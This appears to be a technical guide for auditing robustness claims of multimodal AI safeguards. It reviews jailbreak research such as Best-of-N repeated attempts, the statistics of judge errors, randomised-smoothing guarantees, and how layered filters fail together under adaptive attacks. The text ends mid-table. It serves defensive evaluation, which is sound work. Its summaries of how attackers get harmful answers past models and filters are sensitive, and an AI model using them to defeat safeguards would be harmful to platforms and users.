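*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on repeated attempts. It tested 159 harmful requests by sending randomly varied versions of each one until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. People reviewed every answer that the automated judge flagged.

| Input | Attempts allowed | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
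|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10,000 | 50% | 78% | 89% |
| Images | 7,200 | 25% | 33% | 56% |
| Audio | 7,200 | 59% | Not tested | 71% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the test requests when each was sent once in plain text. When each request was sent repeatedly in varied versions, the rate was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Chance played a large part, since a version that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when sent again.

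These are old models, and the team switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, so the percentages don't describe current products. The images contained the request as written words, which makes them poor evidence about subtle pixel changes. But the percentages rose with repeated attempts for all three kinds of input, so an auditor should expect the same in a multimodal product until a test shows otherwise.

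The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. An auditor who chose the main attack from a trial with few attempts could choose the wrong one.

### Random defences and upload limits

Repetition helps an attacker only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from either the attacker's inputs or randomness in the system. If a system always treats the same file in the same way, uploading it again gives the same result. If a defence picks new settings for every upload, as SmoothShift does, the attacker may get a different result each time without changing the file.

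Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by resubmitting the same image to a random defence. If the defence handles an altered image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. When p is 99%, the chance of handling all of 100 uploads correctly is 37%. A fixed defence that handles 99% of altered images correctly still handles 99% after the attacker resubmits each one 100 times. The team confirmed the effect on small photographs with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every number of copies they tried.

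Fixed settings are also risky, because an informed attacker can optimise against them. With a diffusion purifier, Lucas and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with random noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the purification, not the randomness. Liu and Wei later reported only 16.8% with fixed randomness, which suggests that the attack behind the 67% figure was weak. For a random defence, the auditor should therefore resubmit each altered image as often as the claim allows, and count the item as a failure if any submission succeeds.

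An upload limit reduces N. If each upload has a 0.1% chance of success, a limit of 50 cuts the seller's chance of at least one success from 63% to about 5%. But a seller with 20 accounts can still make 1,000 uploads, which brings the chance back to 63%, so the limit has to apply to the person or the item and not just the account. A service can also close accounts that keep sending forbidden material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful queries to proprietary models for judging often got accounts suspended.

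An auditor who has logged every upload can calculate what a lower limit would have achieved without running the test again. If k of M logged uploads of an item succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

If an attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 uploads, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 uploads. This calculation holds only if the attempts don't build on one another, because an attacker who learns from each reply tends to succeed late in the sequence.

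### Average attack and worst attack

Under robust accuracy, an item counts as lost if any attack defeats it, and the auditor should count attack successes the same way. If three attacks each defeat a different 50 of 500 items, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try all three defeats 150 items, or 30%. The total number of attempts must still stay within the claim's budget.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successfully attacked only if every repeat succeeds, which suits its aim of studying how reliably an attack works. For an attack that works half the time, five attempts give a success rate of 97% if one success is enough, but 3% if all five must succeed. A developer could truthfully quote the 3%, even though one success is enough to put a prohibited knife on sale in the marketplace.

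Unequal attempt budgets can distort a comparison between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the text model Vicuna. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second could draw only one. When the team allowed each attack five responses, and also cut the first from five parallel searches to one, the first trailed by 50 points.

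### Errors in judging success

When an automated judge decides whether an attack worked, its errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, then 1,000 attempts per item will make 63% of items look like failures even if the product never fails.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are scored. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old text model, 100 times each with no attack. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%, while a language model applying a written scoring guide gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. With one answer per request, both methods gave 0%.

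*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. This probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary audits, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals. For the same reason, the study can't show how many successful attacks the flagging judge missed. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total when they are 22%, so its exact rate of false alarms is unclear.

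A human-checked sample can correct the rate if it includes both flagged and cleared answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical formula. If a is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags and b is the share of harmful answers that it misses, then

true rate = (flagged rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* gives realistic error rates for a judge. Three people labelled 375 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge flagged 12 of the 135 harmless answers (8.9%) and missed 19 of the 240 harmful ones (7.9%). These errors almost cancelled out, so the judge flagged 233 answers when 240 were harmful.

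The judge's false alarms and misses wouldn't cancel out for a more robust product. If the same judge flagged 120 of 1,000 answers, or 12%, the corrected rate would be (0.12 − 0.089) / (1 − 0.089 − 0.079) = 3.7%, so the raw rate would be more than three times the corrected one. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 9%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false-alarm rate is estimated from only 135 harmless answers. Having people label more harmless answers would narrow the interval, while testing more of the product's answers would barely change it.

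The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the audit as in the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this may hold for one model and not for another, so an auditor comparing a product with and without its defence should label a sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in the human labels carry over into the judge's estimated error rates, which is a good reason to have several people label each answer.

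How accurate an automated judge must be depends on the conclusion it supports. In an image-attack study, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person and the automated judge agreed on 80% of 250 answers, a sample weighted towards borderline cases. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have moved the success rates by up to 7 percentage points without changing any main ranking. A judge with this accuracy is good enough for ranking attacks but not for checking a success rate against a 2% limit.

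For a limit that low, people should check every flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did. Missed successes are harder to rule out. A test of 500 items with 1,000 attempts each produces 500,000 answers. If people check 500 randomly chosen cleared answers and find no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 0.6%. That allows about 3,000 missed successes, which would be enough to affect every item. Checking the most suspicious answers for each item is better than checking answers at random.

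### When one perturbation works on many inputs

All of these bounds assume independent trials, and attacks often violate that assumption. If a printed note gets one knife past ListingCheck, it will probably work on other knives, so ten photographs of knives contain much less information than ten unrelated items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related items as a group. If the results within a group always agree, the group counts as one observation.

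A common approximation for the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 500 items form 50 groups of ten and ρ is 0.5, there are effectively about 91 items. With no successes, the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 3.2%, and if ρ is 1 it rises to 5.8%. A test without any successes gives no way to estimate ρ, so a cautious auditor would use the number of groups.

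Repeated uploads of one item also form a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups because treating repeated answers to one question as independent makes the estimated error too small. The 500,000 uploads in the ListingCheck test are therefore not 500,000 independent trials.

Sellers can share a note that works, so wider error bars don't solve the whole problem. When testers find such a note, they should try it on every item. They should then test the method, without changing it further, on items that weren't used to develop it, since success on the original ones may be partly luck. The auditor should report how many items the best single perturbation works on as well as the total for all attacks, because eight successes from one note call for a different repair than eight from unrelated tricks.

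### The cost to ordinary use

A low attack success rate means little without the results for ordinary users. For ListingCheck, the auditor should report the system's accuracy on unaltered listings and the share of permitted listings that it wrongly blocks or sends to review. For an assistant, the auditor should report the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. These error rates need upper bounds too. If ListingCheck wrongly stopped 44 of 2,000 permitted listings, the rate would be 2.2% with an upper bound of 2.8%, which supports the claimed limit of 3%. At that rate, a marketplace with 100,000 permitted listings a day would still have about 2,200 of them wrongly stopped daily.

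The auditor should measure all this on the same configuration used in the attack test. Otherwise a developer could use a strict filter for that test and a lenient one for the accuracy test.

The auditor should report delay and cost per input alongside these figures, because a developer is likely to weaken or switch off a defence that makes the product too slow or expensive. Randomised smoothing in its published form runs the model on 100 noisy copies of the input for each answer, according to Lucas and colleagues, so it needs roughly 100 times the computing of a single run. A developer can process the copies in parallel to limit the delay but still has to pay for the computing. The auditor should give both the typical delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of inputs, measured under normal traffic.

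## What a mathematical robustness guarantee proves

A mathematical guarantee gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack test gives only an upper limit, because the guarantee also covers changes no tester has thought of. The main method that works on large models is randomised smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits the method's standard form to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

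### From noise to a radius

The method has four steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the majority answer.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that get this answer, using the exact binomial interval. If p is below one half, give no guarantee.
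4. Compute the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the distribution lies below 2.33. R is a Euclidean distance, so the size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. No change smaller than R can alter the majority answer.

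This works because the majority depends on a whole cloud of noisy copies. Altering the image slightly moves the cloud slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The proof considers every model that could have given the majority answer on a share p of the original cloud, and picks the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. Even for that model, after a move of distance d, the share is still at least

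Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which falls to one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. At a distance of 0.3, at least 87% of noisy copies still get the original answer.

Randomised smoothing is therefore an input-transformation defence with a proof. Unlike noise defences without one, it guarantees that an attacker who knows σ and has the source code gains no advantage within the certified radius, because the proof covers every change up to that size.

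The proof covers the smoothed system, which makes the noisy copies and takes the vote. The original model, run once on the plain image, is as fragile as before. Seferis and colleagues at one point describe their radius as a bound for the original model, but they define it as a property of the smoothed one. An auditor should check that the product takes the vote for every upload, and how many copies it uses. At the edge of the radius, the majority answer's true share of the vote may be barely above one half, so a product that polls 100 copies could return the wrong majority almost half the time, and an attacker could simply upload the image again. It is safer to claim a shorter distance, at which the guaranteed share is well above one half.

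### The radius compared with a 4/255 budget

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A common limit for changes that people hardly notice is 4/255, or 0.0157, per value. An attacker who changes every value by this amount moves the image by √150,528 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1, about ten times the radius of 0.58. If the attacker changes all values equally, a radius of 0.58 covers changes of only up to 0.38/255 per value, which is less than one brightness step.

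Testing more noisy copies would barely help. If the model gave the same answer for all 10,000 copies, the lower bound p at 99.9% confidence would be 0.9993 and the radius would be 0.80. A million unanimous copies would raise the radius only to 1.09. Adding more noise to each copy would also extend the radius, but reaching 6.1 with 10,000 unanimous copies would require a σ of about 1.9, almost twice the distance from black to full brightness. That much noise would leave very little of the photograph for the model to recognise.

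Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of such guarantees, give a general rule for converting a radius from one measure of size to another. If someone has proved a radius r under the p-norm, an attack measured in a q-norm with q > p may succeed at any size above

D^(1/q − 1/p) × r

where D is the number of values in the image. (This p is the norm, not the vote share.) With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√D, which gives the 0.38/255 above. The factor shrinks as images get larger, so an auditor should convert every published radius into the units of the claim before comparing them.

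Exact methods can work directly with a limit on each pixel value. They start with the permitted range of every value and track how much each layer of the network could widen it. But Cullen and colleagues report that these methods need changes to training, restrict the network's design, and take too much time and memory on complex models. Smoothing only requires running the model many times, so all three recent attempts to certify multimodal systems described below use it.

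### Guarantees when the output is text

A guarantee based on a majority vote requires a way to tell when two answers match. This is simple for an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, but a multimodal assistant writes sentences. If it describes the same red car in different words for each of ten noisy copies of a photograph, a count that matches only identical wording will record ten answers with one vote each. The guarantee then can't be applied because no answer has a majority.

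Seferis and colleagues solve this with an "oracle", a second model that sorts the answers. In the simplest version, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless, so the vote has two options. For a robot with a fixed set of commands, the oracle only needs to correct typing errors. In the general version, it compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups answers that have the same meaning. Each answer counts as a vote for its group, and the system returns a representative of the largest group.

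The oracle will make mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of answers, and q is the lower bound on the measured majority share, then the lower bound on the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q is above one half and ε is below one half, this p is at least q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can use q directly without knowing ε.

That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that there are only two kinds of answer and the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose 70% of the noisy answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but misses half of the harmful ones. It then labels 85% of the answers harmless. With σ = 0.5 and sampling error ignored, the radius comes out at 0.52 when it should be 0.26, although the oracle is wrong on only 15% of answers. Judges that miss this many harmful answers are common, as the earlier comparison with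 human verdicts showed. An auditor can avoid the problem by limiting the statement to the oracle's verdict, since the smoothing proof covers that verdict however poor the oracle is.

Even when a majority of the noisy answers is guaranteed to be harmless, almost half can be harmful. The guarantee would be nearly worthless if the product showed the user a noisy answer picked at random. The product has to select an answer that the oracle put in the winning group.

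The team tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, with σ = 0.5 and Gemma 2 as the oracle. The prompts were harmful requests from an earlier study of image jailbreaks. They compared radii at different numbers of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | Average radius, as a share of that with 10,000 copies | Time per image on four A100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50 | Below 50% | About 1.6 s |
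| 100 | About 50% | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | Roughly 80% | About 38 s |

The share for 1,000 copies follows from their finding that 100 copies give about 60% of the radius obtained with 1,000. The results fit a rule they derived: the radius with n copies is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the radius with unlimited copies, where z depends on the confidence level and is about 3.3 in their tests. The rule assumes that most images have a majority share above 0.7.

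The paper's abstract describes the loss from cutting the number of copies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as minimal, but losing half the radius is not minimal for an auditor. The share of prompts with a guarantee fell less, by about 15% when the number of copies dropped from 10,000 to around 100. A small sample can also show early that a guarantee is out of reach. For one of the four prompts that the paper plots, the model gave mostly harmful answers, and a handful of copies would have been enough to predict that the prompt would get no radius. The short times depend on running the copies in parallel, which the team acknowledge may not work in production, where the same processors serve other users.

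These results cover changes to the image while the text stays fixed. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no radius in these tests could exceed about 1.6.

### Guarantees for image features

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of open-ended text by proving a guarantee about the vision encoder. The method averages the encoder's features over many noisy copies of an image, and the proof shows that the averaged features of an altered image stay similar to the features of the clean one. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

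They first measure how well the encoder tolerates noise. The score S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image. After an attack of distance d, the similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ) − 1

This is the earlier formula with S in place of the vote share, rescaled from a share to a similarity. The radius is defined here as the distance up to which similarity stays at 0.5 or more. With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.49.

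Ordinary encoders tolerate noise badly, so the team trained two small networks to help, one that removes noise before the encoder and one that corrects the features after it. The encoder itself stays unchanged. They tested the method with σ = 0.5 on 2,500 photographs from 50 categories, using 10,000 noisy copies of each:

| Encoder | Average feature radius, encoder alone | With the two added networks | Average radius for the predicted category |
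|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 1.14 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.91 |

The last column is larger because features can move some distance before the nearest category changes. The radius is smaller when the alternatives are close together. In a test that matched photographs to captions, the average radius never exceeded 0.16, because many captions describe similar scenes. ListingCheck would face the same difficulty with a banned knife and a permitted kitchen knife.

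The guarantee covers only the features or a simple comparison between them, not the sentences that a language model writes from those features. Xia and colleagues list open-ended generation as a limitation, and their results show that feature similarity can be a poor guide to the final answer. Under one attack on LLaVA-1.5, an adversarially trained encoder kept a higher feature similarity than the smoothed ordinary encoder (0.67 versus 0.59) but gave acceptable captions for fewer images (21% versus 65%).

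Those LLaVA results come from attack tests with a budget of 16/255, which can move even a 224×224 image by a distance of 24, so no guarantee applies to them. In the same tests, accuracy at naming the object in a photograph rose from 3.8% to 87.2%. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the added networks, but the attacks were run in their original configurations, and the paper doesn't mention averaging over the noise. An auditor should ask for tests with attacks that do this before relying on the 87.2%.

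With eight noisy copies, LLaVA took only 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for a single copy. But the radii in the table are based on 10,000 copies, and a product that uses eight only approximates the average that the proof covers. For ordinary smoothing, the paper computes the radius from a lower confidence bound, but for features it describes using the estimated score itself. The auditor should require a lower bound for features too.

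### Changes to image and text together

An image guarantee doesn't protect ListingCheck from a seller who also words the title cleverly. Separate guarantees for the image and the text aren't enough either, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still flip the decision by combining the changes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a joint guarantee. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some tokens in the part of the text where an attacker might append material. The proof is based on the worst-case model under both kinds of noise at once.

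The test of joint image and text smoothing used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a combination of image and text safe or unsafe. The test set was 400 memes whose picture and words are harmless separately but unsafe together. On the 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods gave a guarantee, the average radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one token. The guarantee covered an average of 3.07 added tokens. Smoothing the image alone gave a radius of 3.99, so protecting the text as well reduced the radius only slightly.

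A radius of 3.76 seems far better than 0.58, but most of it comes from a weaker requirement. In ordinary smoothing, the original answer has to keep its majority. Here the "unsafe" share only has to stay above a threshold τ of 0.0046%, and the radius for an image-only attack is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Φ⁻¹(0.000046) is about −3.9. With σ = 1, an image that the model classifies as unsafe in exactly half of the noisy copies therefore gets a radius of 3.9, compared with zero under a majority rule.

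Delattre and colleagues call the low threshold conservative, because an attacker has to drive the "unsafe" share almost to zero to break the guarantee. This is fair only if the product blocks everything above the threshold. The threshold is 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. If an input's "unsafe" share were exactly at the threshold, a filter that classified 10,000 noisy copies of it would see no "unsafe" verdict 63% of the time, and a filter that blocked on a single such verdict would probably stop many harmless uploads. Within the guaranteed limits, the team's own attack raised the "safe" share to about 74% on average, so a filter that followed the majority would typically have let those memes through. This reads the 74% figure as a probability, the only reading that fits the paper's conclusion that no guarantee failed. The auditor should therefore ask for the radius at the threshold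 that the product actually uses.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker can add more tokens. With σ = 0.5, three added tokens and an image distance of 0.5, it held for 38% of examples. With five or more tokens, it held for almost none. If the attacker could replace words anywhere in the text, the guarantee covered an average of only 0.33 changes, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe combination safe.

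The full calculation took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. At that speed, 500 test items would take nearly three days. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average radius from 2.07 to 1.55. That is practical for an audit, but no marketplace could do it for every upload.

### Whether guarantees amount to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that such guarantees may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a radius measures the distance from an image to the nearest one that would change the model's answer, and is no evidence that the answer is right. A model that labelled every listing "allowed" would have a guarantee on every photograph. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a guarantee, so ListingCheck could not use a new upload's radius to tell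 whether a seller had tampered with it.

They also warn that attackers can use certified radii to learn where not to search, and they recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model. They expect a "guaranteed" product to make its owners complacent about other defences. Current radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. Most of the proofs limit changes by one measure of distance, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to that limit.

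Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that people will hear "guarantee" as a promise of general safety. They draw a parallel with privacy guarantees that companies have turned into advertising, but do not measure whether owners of guaranteed models relax their other defences. They also argue that non-technical readers will rely on robustness guarantees even if these are meant as research tools for experts.

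An auditor knows the right answer for every test image, and so can count only the images that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least the claimed distance. Papers call this share certified accuracy. A model that labels every image "allowed" would then fail on every prohibited item. Cullen and colleagues accept the usual interpretation of a radius when the true answer is known. They object that the true answer is unknown in deployment, which is a problem for live uploads but not for a test set.

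A guarantee complements an attack test by setting a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the CLIP experiment by Xia and colleagues, 50.0% of images had a correct category and a guarantee at distance 1, while 87.0% kept the correct category under the strongest attack tried at that distance. Sampling error aside, robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The attack aimed to distort the features rather than change the category, so the true figure may be well below 87%, and the attack test alone could not rule out a figure near zero.

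An auditor can accept a guarantee as evidence for a claim that specifies the smoothed system, the test images, the measure of distance, the radius and the confidence level. Cullen and colleagues are right about how developers are likely to advertise guarantees, but their argument does not rule out this use. A missing guarantee is weaker evidence, because the image may be vulnerable or the proof may just be too cautious. The auditor should therefore attack images without a guarantee first.

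### Attacks outside any small radius

Many of the easiest attacks make changes that are large in Euclidean distance, even if a person would consider them minor. The distances below are for a 224×224 colour image in which the attacker changes each affected value by half the brightness range.

| Attack | Why a small radius does not cover it |
|---|---|
| A note or printed words in the scene | If the note covers 5% of the image, the distance is about 43 |
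| A sticker or patch | A patch of only 20 by 20 pixels gives a distance of about 17 |
| Shifting, rotating or cropping the photograph | Almost every pixel value may change, although the scene looks the same |
| A picture hidden in an upload so that it appears after resizing | The model receives an entirely different picture |
| Instructions planted in a web page, document or title | The attacker doesn't need to change the image at all |
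| Instructions planted in a recording | None of the three methods above covers sound |

Stable features would not help against planted instructions, which, as Jain and colleagues explain, exploit the model's ability to follow instructions.

Some of these attacks need a different proof. Seferis and colleagues point to versions of smoothing for geometric changes such as rotation. For patches, another method runs the model on random subsets of the input and takes a vote over the results, which limits the influence of any small region. Delattre and colleagues tried a version of it on their memes and got no guarantee for any example, probably because an unsafe combination disappears when the model sees only fragments of the image and text. ListingCheck's claim covers sellers who place printed words and objects in the scene. None of the guarantees reported here would support that part of the claim,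 so its developer would have to rely on attack tests.

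## Whether one defence, or several together, can support a claim

Suppose ListingCheck's developer installs a vision encoder trained to resist attacks and asks the auditor to accept it as the product's only protection, while a competitor offers five weaker safeguards applied one after another. Which design better supports a robustness claim depends on how broad the claim is and on whether the five safeguards fail on the same inputs.

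### The case for relying on one defence

One defence can be enough if the claim covers only what that defence protects against. A developer who claims no more than a smoothing proof establishes doesn't need a second defence, because the proof rules out every attack covered by the claim. Such a claim is still true, though less useful because current proofs cover only small changes to the input.

A single defence is also easier to test well. Testers can spend all their time on it, and when an attack fails they know what stopped it. Every extra component adds settings that can drift and sometimes a weakness of its own, as the attack on image resizing showed.

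For attacks without a usable proof, the best candidate is adversarial training. Malik and colleagues write the method for a multimodal model as

min over θ of the average over (x, p, y) of max L(θ; x + δ, p, y), for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's weights, p for the user's prompt and y for the right answer. For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current model to find damaging changes (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images (the outer minimum). The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. A model that saw only a fixed set of altered images could learn to handle those and stay vulnerable to others. The repetition is expensive. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven passes through the model instead of one.

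Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, because it trains the model only against the worst changes found by the attack used in training. But the defence is entirely in the model's weights, so a strong gradient attack on the complete model already takes it into account. This may be why adversarial training has held up while so many other image defences have been broken.

Recent defences for vision-language models have brought modest gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested several encoders in LLaVA at 8/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model failed almost completely. The paper's own method beat FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions. It beat TeCoA, an older method designed for image classification, by 8.0 points on captions and 0.6 percentage points on questions. The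 lead over FARE is much smaller than the one Malik and colleagues got with their web-scale encoder, although the two papers' attacks may differ in strength.

Two teams with competing methods have now attacked FARE, and such teams have a reason to attack hard, so this is decent independent evidence that its robustness is genuine. However, even the best model that Malik and colleagues trained answered only 30% of questions correctly under their stronger attack, while ListingCheck has to stop 98% of prohibited items. Choosing between two labels at 4/255 is easier than answering open questions at 8/255, so these figures don't rule out reaching 98% with robust training alone, but nothing published suggests that it would be enough.

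### What one defence leaves open

A robust encoder does not protect against a misleading title or a note taped to a knife. ListingCheck's claim covers both attacks, so even a perfect encoder would support only part of it.

A product with many defences can have the same problem. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculated how often three kinds of attack would get past a text assistant as its developer added safeguards. The detection rates are assumptions, not measurements:

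| Attack | Model alone | With input filter | With output filter too | With a control made for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user types a forbidden instruction | 40% | 12% | 6% | None added |
| A retrieved document contains the instruction | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2% |
| The user asks for documents they have no right to see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

In the last row, three safeguards stop no attacks because an unauthorised request can look ordinary, and only a check on the user's permissions helps. An auditor should therefore count the defences separately for each kind of attack in the claim.

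The other objection to a single defence is that one discovery can end the protection. If ListingCheck relies on its encoder and someone publishes a method that beats the encoder, the certificate is false from that day. Researchers broke 13 image defences in 2020 and 12 language-model defences in 2025, which suggests that such discoveries are common. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough, so systems need several layers of protection. It compares AI with nuclear power, where operators have monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable plants. The argument works only if the layers don't all fail together.

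### The arithmetic of layers

If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If instead an attack that gets past the first defence has a 60% chance of getting past the second, and then a 60% chance of getting past the third, the share is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%, or 36 times as much. ListingCheck would meet its 2% limit in the first case and exceed it in the second, although each defence tested alone misses 10% of attacks in both.

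For two defences with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two defences' failures, which is zero if they are independent. With miss rates of 10%, the 60% chance corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. That is within the range found in an experiment on seven text safeguards, cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), where the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure.

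Defences that have nothing in common can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 90% of attacked photographs are easy and each of three defences misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each defence misses 82%. Each defence then misses 10% overall. Even if the three fail independently within each group, 5.5% of the photographs get past all of them, and nearly all of those are hard ones. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* credits this idea to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software that separate teams had written for the same task.

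Shared parts make matters worse. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which deals with safety engineering at a particle accelerator, gives an approximation for two barriers with a common cause of failure:

chance that both fail ≈ q + (1 − q) × p₁p₂

where q is the chance that the common cause disables both. With q at 2% and each barrier missing 10%, the result is 3.0%, and no improvement to either barrier can bring it below 2%. In ListingCheck, the model and an image filter might both use SigLIP 2, so that one altered photograph fools both. Darapaneni and colleagues give two more examples: a judge model from the same family as the model it checks, and input and output filters that both fail to understand Telugu written in Latin letters. Using different designs helps, but the auditor still has to measure whether they fail separately.

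### A stack with one working layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small text model, using 100 harmful requests and attacks that took each safeguard into account. With no safeguard, the main attack succeeded on 74% of requests. A guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers, reduced this to 3%. Running the model on several garbled copies of the prompt and taking a vote reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards had no measurable effect when used alone, so nearly all the protection against that attack came from the guard model.

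The guard's success also depended on the type of attack. A second type got past it on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search effort the first had used. A developer who had tested only the first would have thought the guard more than six times as effective.

The tests did not show that any two safeguards failed on different requests. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation between their failures, so much of the shared failure probably came from some requests being easier to attack than others.

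Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that researchers often confuse three measurements. The first is whether the same requests are vulnerable under both defences when the attacker writes a new prompt for each defence. The second is whether a single prompt gets past both defences, which is what the formula needs. The third, and the one that matters to a buyer, is how often an attacker beats the assembled system. Neither of the others can replace it. In their own tests, multiplying the separate results underestimated attack success in every comparison precise enough to judge. It also underestimated the share of harmless requests refused, which was predicted to be 60% but measured at 83%. The harmless requests in such tests resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but the error would matter just as much for ListingCheck's 3% limit.

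### Attackers look for inputs that pass every layer

An adaptive attacker needs only one permitted variant of a photograph that gets past every layer, however rare such variants are. If three independent layers together let through 0.1% of uploads, a seller with 1,000 attempts would probably still get one past them. A search that adjusts the photograph against all the layers at once can do much better than random attempts.

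*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for image classifiers, images optimised against a whole combination of defences can defeat it. One such combination, feature squeezing, compares the model's predictions for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who ignored the defence. The new attack succeeded on every image tried, with only small changes to each. It also succeeded every time against a group of specialist classifiers that vote, though this took 81% more distortion than attacking an undefended classifier.

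He and colleagues also combined three detectors from unrelated papers, so that any one of them could reject an image. This raised the distortion that the attack needed by only about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, which people still couldn't see. They then checked how often an image made to fool one detector also fooled another:

| Image made to fool | Also fools Gong's detector | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
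|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
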